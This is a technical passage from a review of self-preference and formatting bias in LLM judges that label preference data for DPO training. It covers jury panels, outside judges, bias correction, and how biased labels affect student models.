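In the best-known test of a panel, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked whether three cheap judges could replace GPT-4. Their jury consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Command R from Cohere, the researchers' own company. On factual questions, each juror compared an answer with a known correct one, and the majority decided. On chat prompts, the researchers averaged the jurors' scores, which ranged from 1 to 5.

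The first three rows below give agreement with human annotators beyond chance (Cohen's kappa). The last row gives the correlation between a judge's ranking of chat models and the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes.

| Task | GPT-4 | Best single juror | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
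| Chat ranking | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on every task, but it was hardly better than its best member on the factual ones. Part of the gap between the jury and GPT-4 came from the prompt. On Natural Questions, an instruction not to overthink the task raised GPT-4's kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the jury's to 0.699, so one poor member can lower the kappa of a three-model jury.

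Verga and colleagues looked for bias on two sets of questions that require several searches, comparing the accuracy each judge gave each model with the accuracy people gave it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the jury, the smallest of any judge, and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the largest. On one of the sets, each model received its most generous mark, relative to the human one, when it judged itself. The spread includes every kind of error, so the fall from 6.1 to 2.2 doesn't measure how much self-preference the jury removed.

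The jurors also voted on their own answers, and the study did not test having them abstain from those votes. Seven of the nine models in the chat ranking came from the jurors' families, and the other two came from Mistral. If all three jurors favoured models from their own families by the same amount, the seven would keep their order, but Mistral's models would score lower relative to them.

The chat ranking is the closest of these tests to preference labelling, because judges in the factual tests were given the correct answer. It covers nine models, which form 36 pairs. The published rank correlations with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) are 0.778 for the jury and 0.667 for GPT-4. These correspond to 32 pairs in the same order as the human ranking for the jury and 30 for GPT-4, so the jury's advantage is two pairs.

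The jury's cost advantage was much clearer. At the prices of the time, all three jurors together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the jury was seven to eight times cheaper. A panel of frontier models doesn't have this advantage. Labelling Tülu 3's prompts with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $10,000, so three judges at that price would cost about $30,000.

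### When the outsider is further from people

A judge with no answer in the pool cannot show self-preference, but it can still be a worse judge. For example, in UltraFeedback's human check, Cui and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet repeat GPT-4's comparisons of their model UltraLM-13B-PPO with older OpenAI models. They then compared both judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three people on the 266 pairs that had a majority.

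| UltraLM's win rate according to | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

Results from Claude, the judge from another family, differed from people's by 11.8 points on average, and GPT-4's differed by 3.0 points. Claude was slightly closer to people than GPT-4 was on Evol-Instruct, but only because it almost never declared a tie there (1.4% of pairs, against 17.6% for people). Among the pairs with a winner, UltraLM won 83% according to people, 63% according to GPT-4 and 60% according to Claude.

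These figures show the danger of using one outside model's verdicts as the reference. GPT-4 gave UltraLM a win rate 8.8 points lower than Claude did, and the rival models came from OpenAI, so anyone who treated Claude as neutral would conclude that GPT-4 had favoured its own family. On average, the human votes do not support that conclusion, though they are a rough guide, with about 89 pairs per benchmark. The figures also do not show that GPT-4 was an accurate judge, because its average gap is small only as a result of two larger gaps in opposite directions.

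A panel of outside judges can also share an error. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records. This required more than 10,000 marks, too many for its expert panels, so the study averaged the marks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were not told which model they were marking. The three agreed so closely that using the median instead of the mean made little difference, but they were consistently stricter than the experts. The researchers could correct for this because they had 300 expert marks for comparison. Uniform strictness would not change which of two answers wins, but a shared preference for a certain style would, and agreement among the judges would not reveal it.

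How much a panel gains depends on how far its members' errors overlap. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

Averaging eight judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to an eighth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 56%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%.

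Goel and colleagues give reason to expect such overlap, since their judges favoured models whose mistakes were similar to the judges' own. They measured similarity on many questions, about 8,700 for nearly every model they compared with the judge Gemma 2 27B, so sampling noise should be small. A developer could therefore choose judges by how rarely they make the same mistakes, instead of relying on company names.

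### Subtracting an estimated bias

A developer who has some human scores can keep the original judge and correct its scores. With the statistical model of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the developer estimates the bonus the judge gives to its own answers or to answers from related models, then subtracts it. In their illustration, a judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another answer that people rate as equally good. The estimated bonus is 0.25, so subtracting it leaves both answers at 0.40.

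One study estimated real bonuses by having nine models answer 596 chat and summarisation prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Trained annotators scored the same answers on six aspects, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The judges were generous, with most average scores between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. The bonuses were around 0.02, which is no more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also only about 0.02 apart, so a bonus that size could decide which ranked higher.

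For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bonus was larger on factual correctness than on other aspects. Most judges also showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries, so a correction estimated on summaries could be too small for chat data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend separate estimates for each aspect, and for answers from inside and outside the judge's family. They suggest that a limited number of human scores can then support estimates for a much larger set of model scores.

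Subtracting a judge's average bonus for its own answers should work better for correcting a model's average score than for correcting individual labels, many of which could still be wrong. If GPT-4's average bonus in UltraFeedback were 0.1, subtracting it from the scores of GPT-4's answers would turn every tie into a loss but reverse none of their leads, since the smallest possible lead is 0.25. If the bonus were 0.3, the subtraction would reverse every 0.25-point lead, including those where GPT-4's answer was better.

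### Testing judges on equally good answers

Another approach is to measure judges' biases first and choose a judge with little bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to do this without human scores. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five aspects, and the researchers averaged the results. They treated two answers to the same prompt as equally good if their averages were within 0.25 points.

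Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against an equally good one from another model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times. From this rate they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer both times when the pair came from two other models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer twice | Baseline | Difference |
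|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly marked them down. A negative bias also distorts training data, because the teacher's text then appears too often as the rejected response. The two DeepSeek models show that a fair judge's successor may not be fair, so a developer would have to test each new version.

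The figures depend heavily on the scores used to decide which answers were "equally good". GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between two "equally good" answers. However, when three experts grouped answers of similar quality, their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had picked hard cases.

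Under Yang and colleagues' formula, the baseline cannot remove general preferences for length or style, although they say it does. Each answer in a pair by other models takes a turn as the designated one, and the judge can choose at most one of them twice, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that favours long answers and writes them would still show a positive difference. It would also favour other models' long answers, which is a different problem from favouring its own text.

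Some of the results need checking. The paper says it leaves out the families of the two scoring models, but it includes Gemma, which comes from Google, as does Gemini, one of the scorers. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the test paired them with rivals that were actually better, and Gemma's self-preference is larger than the table shows. The overall figure of +0.124 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking cannot be the average of its figures for each kind of task, because the three main kinds make up 86% of the prompts and their figures are all above 0.33.

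The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four of the judges that favoured themselves. Each judge picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided its verdict. Bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average fall for the other three was between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

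Scoring the 2,000 answers with GPT-5 and Gemini cost $77.81. Yang and colleagues estimate that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Such a test is therefore cheap compared with labelling a large dataset, but a developer would still need some human scores to know whether the two models' scores were fair.

### Re-scoring datasets that already exist

An outside model can check labels that a teacher has already assigned. Djuhera and colleagues did this with the reward model FsfairX, whose scores contradicted the labels on 20–30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data. A second reward model gave similar results. There was less disagreement in a dataset that contains only code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot.

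FsfairX is not an OpenAI model, but it is related to some of the models that wrote answers in the pools. Its developers built it from Llama 3 8B, and both UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 contain answers from Llama models. Its disagreements with GPT-4 could therefore partly reflect a preference for Llama answers.

Djuhera and colleagues report that pairs in the wrong order make the trained models worse. UltraMix, their mixture without such pairs, beats Tülu 3's data on key benchmarks while being 30% smaller. This improvement can't all be attributed to the label check, because the researchers also selected for good prompts and useful kinds of task, and found that filtering on one signal alone was not enough.

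Checking pairs also misses most of the effect of self-preference on which text a student learns from. In the invented UltraFeedback example, GPT-4 wrongly ranks its own answer first in 15% of the pools that contain one. Suppose that this answer is really the second best of the four. Under Zephyr's rule, the best answer becomes the rejected response in only a third of these cases, or 5% of the pools. A perfect outside judge would remove those pairs but correctly keep the pairs from the other 10%, because GPT-4's answer is better than the rejected response. The student would still see GPT-4's text as the chosen response more often than under a fair judge.

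To correct this, the outside judge has to score every response in the pool. In UltraFeedback, it would need to rescore only the pools where GPT-4 might have judged its own answer, about 15,050 of 63,967. The roster included no Anthropic models, so a Claude model could score these pools without judging its own answers or a sibling's. Claude 3 Sonnet's record above suggests that a developer should first compare the Claude model's judgments with human ones.

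### Leaving the teacher's answers out

The simplest way to stop a teacher from favouring its own answers is to keep them out of the pool. A developer could do this for UltraFeedback without new labels. Deleting GPT-4's answers would remove 2/17 (about 12%) of all possible pairs but no prompts, because every affected pool would still have three answers. If the developer also deleted gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, the 4.4% of pools that had contained both models would still have two answers each, enough for a pair.

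However, GPT-4 scored the four answers together, so its own answer may have influenced the scores of the others, for example by making a brief answer look worse. Deleting its answer afterwards cannot undo that. A new dataset avoids the problem if the teacher never answers the prompts.

Deleting the teacher's answers removes some of the best text. In the invented example, it removes the best answer for 9.4% of all prompts. The loss would matter more if the pool came from only a few models and the teacher was far better than the others. Geng and colleagues used a filtered version of UltraFeedback that still improved a small Llama model, but it left out all the strong models, so the effect of excluding only the teacher is unknown.

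Excluding the judge's own answers also leaves family preference in place. UltraFeedback's pools would still contain answers from models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on text from OpenAI's models. Removing every such model would be difficult because developers often do not disclose their training data. Using a judge from outside the pool's known families avoids part of this problem and lets the developer keep all the answers.

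## Training on data in which the teacher's text is preferred

Outside judges cost money, and smaller pools lose good answers. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how the teacher's labels affect the student. A teacher's answer can become the chosen response because it is better, because the judge prefers its format, or because the judge prefers its own text. DPO treats these cases alike, since its loss uses only the two texts and which one was chosen. The student benefits from learning better answers, but it learns nothing useful from a judge's preference for bold type or for its own phrasing.

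### How hard the labels pull

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss exactly. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, that model is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that response $y$ turns up as the chosen and as the rejected text. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. A response gains probability if it is chosen more often than it is rejected, whatever the reason.

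In the invented UltraFeedback example, GPT-4's text was chosen twice as often as it was rejected under fair labels, and 3.7 times as often under GPT-4's own labels. Suppose the student can write either like GPT-4 or in some other way, and $\beta$ is 1. Training to the minimum of the loss then multiplies the student's odds of writing like GPT-4 by 2 under fair labels and by 3.7 under GPT-4's. On a log scale, quality accounts for 53% of the increase under GPT-4's labels and self-preference for 47%.

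This calculation does not depend on the share of pools that contain GPT-4's text. Drawing responses from several models slows the student's movement towards the teacher's style, but it doesn't change where the loss is lowest.

The formula is not a forecast, because real training stops after a few passes over the data, long before the student reaches the factors the formula gives. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the two factors become about 1,000 and 440,000.

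### Formats that GPT-4 likes

A judge's preference for a format can look like self-preference if the judge also writes in that format. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferred and unpreferred responses in several datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, such as an opening "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

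The lengths show how the datasets differ:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response | Unpreferred response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The gap in UltraFeedback is even smaller than the one in the human votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback averages GPT-4's separate scores for four aspects, such as truthfulness, whereas the other datasets record an overall preference. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. AlpacaEval compares every model with GPT-4, so each pair contains one of the judge's own answers, and the 36% combines GPT-4's preference for length with any preference it has for its own text.

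A second test removes that complication. The researchers took answers by seven small open models, none from OpenAI, and deleted one feature from each. This gave them 200 pairs per feature, with the two texts in each pair differing only in that feature. A judge unaffected by the feature would prefer the version with it in 50% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | Zephyr-7B |
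|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 37.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| Link | 87.3% | 64.5% | 58.0% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15.0% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| List | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.0% |

(The list row is less certain than the others. The paper's detailed counts of wins and ties give 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.)

GPT-4 Turbo wrote none of the text in these pairs, so its preferences here are purely about format. They can outweigh content. In one example, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers both reach 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the one with the more formal mathematics, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold.

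Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels of public datasets with the reward model FsfairX, which favours bold text at least as much as GPT-4 Turbo does. A check with FsfairX would therefore keep most pairs that GPT-4 had mislabelled because of bold text, though it might catch those mislabelled because of an emoji.

Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback's labels, so its column gives some idea of the effect of training on them. Zhang and colleagues scored each text by how much more probable it is under Zephyr than under the model Zephyr started from. By that measure, training had not made Zephyr favor bold text. But fewer than 2% of the responses in these datasets contain any, so GPT-4 had few chances to reward it. The newer Llama 3 8B chat model uses bold in about 43% of its answers. In pools from models like that, the same preference for bold in the judge would affect many more pairs.

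### How a taste in format reaches the student

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to change a model. They built 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those with the feature under study (lists or bold text), and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had the feature and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold text to 88%.

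They used a reward model with both biases to train a Llama 3 8B student that rarely wrote in bold. In ordinary DPO, the student learned from one fixed set of pairs. In the iterative version, the student wrote new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model labelled them. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, also has the reward model score new answers throughout training.

| Student | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (maths) |
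|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| DPO, one fixed set | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |

The student trained iteratively used bold text more than six times as often as the student trained on a fixed set. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, it was about as biased as the fixed-set student was after 60,000. New answers give a student more chances to produce features that the reward model scores highly, and adding bold text is easier than improving an answer.

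The added pairs can't explain the whole rise. In a separate test, DPO made a student use more bold text and lists even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs. The paper also lists an earlier model that two of the same researchers had helped build. It had the same starting point, but its reward model was trained without the deliberate additions. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary preference data was apparently enough to cause a rise.

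A GPT-4 judge awards the AlpacaEval 2 scores, and the benchmark corrects for length but not for bold text or lists. Some of the rise from 10.2 to 33.1 may therefore reflect the judge's formatting preferences. The maths score, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, rose by less than four points.

Format can also account for some apparent family preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their Llama-based reward model that separated the reward for bold text and lists from the rest of the score. This cut the model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. When they ranked the same eight models with the standard and corrected versions, all four Llama models placed one to three places lower under the corrected version, and the other four, which included Claude and GPT-4, placed higher. A fixed-answer comparison would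 have counted some of the Llama models' original advantage as family preference, although it came from a preference for bold text and lists. Eight models are too few to show how common this is.

### Training without the teacher's text or labels

If the teacher's answers and labels added much, a student should do worse without them. Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, which used GPT-4o as its judge. They kept the prompts and the student, an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they generated one response with Qwen 2.5 3B and another with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected.

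| | Before preference tuning | Tülu 3's data | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 76.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Nearly all of the size rule's lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other ten benchmarks, the two students' average scores differ by at most a tenth of a point. Yet GPT-4o itself rated the chosen responses in Tülu 3's data clearly higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98.

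The teacher's influence was not entirely removed, because the student's supervised fine-tuning had already included answers by GPT-4o. The result also depended on the pair of small models. The average was 61.1 when Llama 3.2 3B was preferred over Llama 3.2 1B, and 59.3 when Qwen 2.5 1.5B was preferred over Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On six safety benchmarks, training with the best Qwen pair gave a slightly lower score than training on Tülu 3's data (85.5 against 87.3), while the Llama pair gave a higher one (89.3).

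Geng and colleagues attribute the match to the average gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. They built 21 datasets from different pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model. Students improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The gap in Tülu 3's data is within the range where students had levelled off.

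This would protect a dataset from moderate self-preference. Suppose a judge wrongly ranks its own answer first in 3.5% of pools, as in the invented UltraFeedback example, and each of those answers is half a point worse than the one it displaces. The average gap then shrinks by less than 0.02 points, which would hardly affect a student on the flat part of the curve, at least in its benchmark scores.

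In one exception, training on pairs with a chosen response from Qwen 2.5 72B and a rejected response from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suspect this happens when both responses are much better than the student's own, because DPO then lowers the probability of good answers. A pool of only very strong models could carry the same risk, regardless of the judge.

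### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the pairs written by the 3B and 1.5B models. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Qwen models wrote every response, so GPT-4o could not have been favouring its own text, and any effect on the student must come from GPT-4o's judgement of quality or its taste.

The student trained with GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, and the one trained with the size rule averaged 63.4. The student with GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on AlpacaEval 2, where its answers were about 200 characters longer on average. AlpacaEval 2 deducts credit for extra length, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the known tendency of model judges to favor long responses.

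A judge's preferences could plausibly shape a student's habits in this way, but the 200-character figure may overstate the effect. Part of the difference between the two students could come from the size rule, which favours short text in this dataset. Chosen responses average 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In Tülu 3's own data, where GPT-4o labelled responses from a much more varied set of models, chosen and rejected responses are almost equally long, at 444 and 441 tokens.

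The comparison also shows that benchmark averages are insensitive to label changes. About a fifth of the labels differed, and the average moved by half a point. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model, then reversed every label. The average fell from 64.3 to 63.2. If the effect is proportional, reversing 3.5% of the labels would lower the average by about 0.04 points, which is too little for any benchmark average to detect. Near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge was fair.

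### When the teacher's answer is always the chosen one

Some developers skip the judge and always label the strong teacher model's answer as the chosen response. A teacher acting as judge would produce the same labels if it always preferred its own answers. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this recipe with others on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen series. They used the same 10,000 prompts for each recipe and trained each student on the resulting pairs with DPO.

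The choice of recipe hardly affected average performance on general tasks. Each student's averages over five benchmarks were within two points of one another, though scores on individual benchmarks sometimes differed more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen text, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, against 47% with the original dataset, but its TruthfulQA score was higher by about the same amount.

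Safety was different. The researchers built the training pairs from prompts about safety, then gave each student 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating, averaged here over the six students.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Most harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| The one people chose in the original dataset | The student's own | 56% |
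| A larger open model's | The student's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | The student's own | 54% |
| Best of a pool from six small models | Worst of that pool | 28% |
| The original dataset's pairs, with human labels | | 26% |
| Best of a pool from 11 models, GPT-4o included | Worst of that pool | 22% |
| Best of the student's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last two pool recipes and in the six-model one. GPT-4o's answers were the worst choice for only one student, Llama 2 7B, which then had 53% of its replies in the most harmful category. For the other students, the human-chosen responses or those of a larger open model did as badly or worse. With 100 requests per student, the differences among the three assigned recipes are within the noise.

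GPT-4o's answers were also in the pool of 11 models, and that recipe led to fewer than half as many harmful replies, so GPT-4o's text was not harmful in itself. The difference lies in how the pairs were made. When GPT-4o always wrote the chosen response and the student always wrote the rejected one, the label could be predicted from which model wrote the response. A simple linear classifier could separate the two sets of responses almost perfectly.

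Wang and colleagues found that the training loss then fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The gradient of the DPO loss explains why this matters. If $m$ is the scaled difference inside the loss, the push that a pair gives the student is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m$ is 0, and falls to 0.007 when $m$ reaches 5. If a superficial feature distinguishes the texts, the student can raise $m$ by learning that feature, and it then learns almost nothing more from the pairs. With only the student's own answers, the loss stayed relatively high and fell slowly.

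How easily the responses can be told apart only partly explains the results. Across all the students and recipes, safety was best when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. When it could hardly separate them, the labels probably carried too little information about safety. The researchers do not know which features the students learned. For one student, the share of most harmful replies went from 51% to 49% when they matched the lengths of the human-chosen and self-written responses, to 60% when they cleaned up stray formatting, and to 53% when they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because the rule rejects the student's own answer even when it is the safer of the two.

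These results show the harm that teacher-heavy data can do, but they don't measure self-preference, because no judge selected GPT-4o's answers. A biased judge would produce a much weaker link between author and label. In the invented UltraFeedback example, GPT-4's text is chosen in 67% of the pairs that contain it under fair labels and 79% under GPT-4's labels, compared with 100% for GPT-4o's text in the assigned pairs.

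The assigned recipe may also pass on more of the teacher's style than ordinary labelling does. Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen responses are fixed and the student keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text. The two methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback's prompts (37.6 and 35.8). Li and colleagues found that a judge favoured its students much less when they learned from its labels than when they imitated its text. That difference could shrink if the teacher's answer is nearly always the chosen one.

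### The case for keeping the teacher's answers

Pan and colleagues argue that good chosen responses are what makes DPO work. If they are right, removing the best writer from the pool is a mistake, even when its labels are biased. They started from the same 8B student as Geng and colleagues and ranked five answers to each prompt by a reward model's scores. With UltraFeedback's prompts and the worst answer as the rejected one, raising the chosen response from the fourth-best answer to the best lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always chosen, the quality of the rejected one mattered less, with scores between 33.6 and 36.5.

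A further set of comparisons separates the quality of the chosen response from the gap between the two:

| What the researchers changed | What they held steady | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses | A wide gap | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen responses | A narrow gap | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| A wider gap | The better set's chosen responses | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| A wider gap | Another set's chosen responses | 28.4 → 29.2 |

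The paper also reports gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differed in quality, so the last two rows are a better test of the gap's effect.

"Quality" here means a reward model's score, and a GPT-4 judge scores the responses in AlpacaEval 2. If both give higher scores to the same formats, part of the gain of 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 could come from formatting. Higher-quality chosen responses also raised scores on benchmarks that a program can mark, though by less, with gains of 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU, 1.9 to 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K.

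Pan and colleagues also argue theoretically that if a good response never appears in the data, the DPO loss has no term that would raise its probability. This holds when each response is treated separately, but a neural network generalises from one text to others, and a student can evidently improve beyond the text it learns from. When Geng and colleagues trained their student to prefer answers by Llama 3.2 3B to those of the 1B model, its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, while the 3B model scores 75.7.

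The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen responses from a model much weaker than the student limited the gains. They found little further benefit once the chosen text was about as good as the student's own, but they looked at an average over 11 benchmarks. The largest effects in the other study are on AlpacaEval 2, where the size rule scored 36.1, close to the 36.5 for the best of five answers, though the size rule had many more prompts.

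The figures from Pan and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much self-preference lowers a student's score by making the chosen responses worse. Moving every chosen response from the second-best answer to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.6 points. If a biased judge picked the second-best answer in 3.5% of pools, the loss would be about 0.2 points, and at 40% of pools it would be about 2.2 points. Based on the medical rankings, a judge like GPT-5.6 Terra could reach 40% when its own answer is in every pool. The estimate assumes that the loss is proportional to the share of pools affected and leaves out any change in the student's style.

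### Changing only the judge

An experiment on self-preference in training would keep the response pools fixed, include one judge's own answers in them, and vary only which judge labels them. Geng, Pan, Wang, Zhang and their colleagues did not run this comparison. The closest result is from Tülu 3, where students trained on labels from GPT and Llama judges scored within 0.7 points of one another, but the pools contained none of those judges' own answers. Li and colleagues trained students on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, and each judge later slightly favoured the student trained on its labels. This could have happened because the students learned the judge's format preferences from the labels.

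UltraFeedback would be a suitable dataset for testing this, with a Claude model relabelling the pools that contain GPT-4's answers. Researchers could then train one copy of a student model on GPT-4's labels and another on Claude's. A third copy, trained on GPT-4's labels for versions of the answers with the formatting removed, would help to distinguish a preference for GPT-4's text from a preference for bold type and lists. Changing a few per cent of the labels barely affects benchmark averages, so the researchers would need to measure the students' writing directly, for example with a classifier that estimates how closely it resembles GPT-4's.
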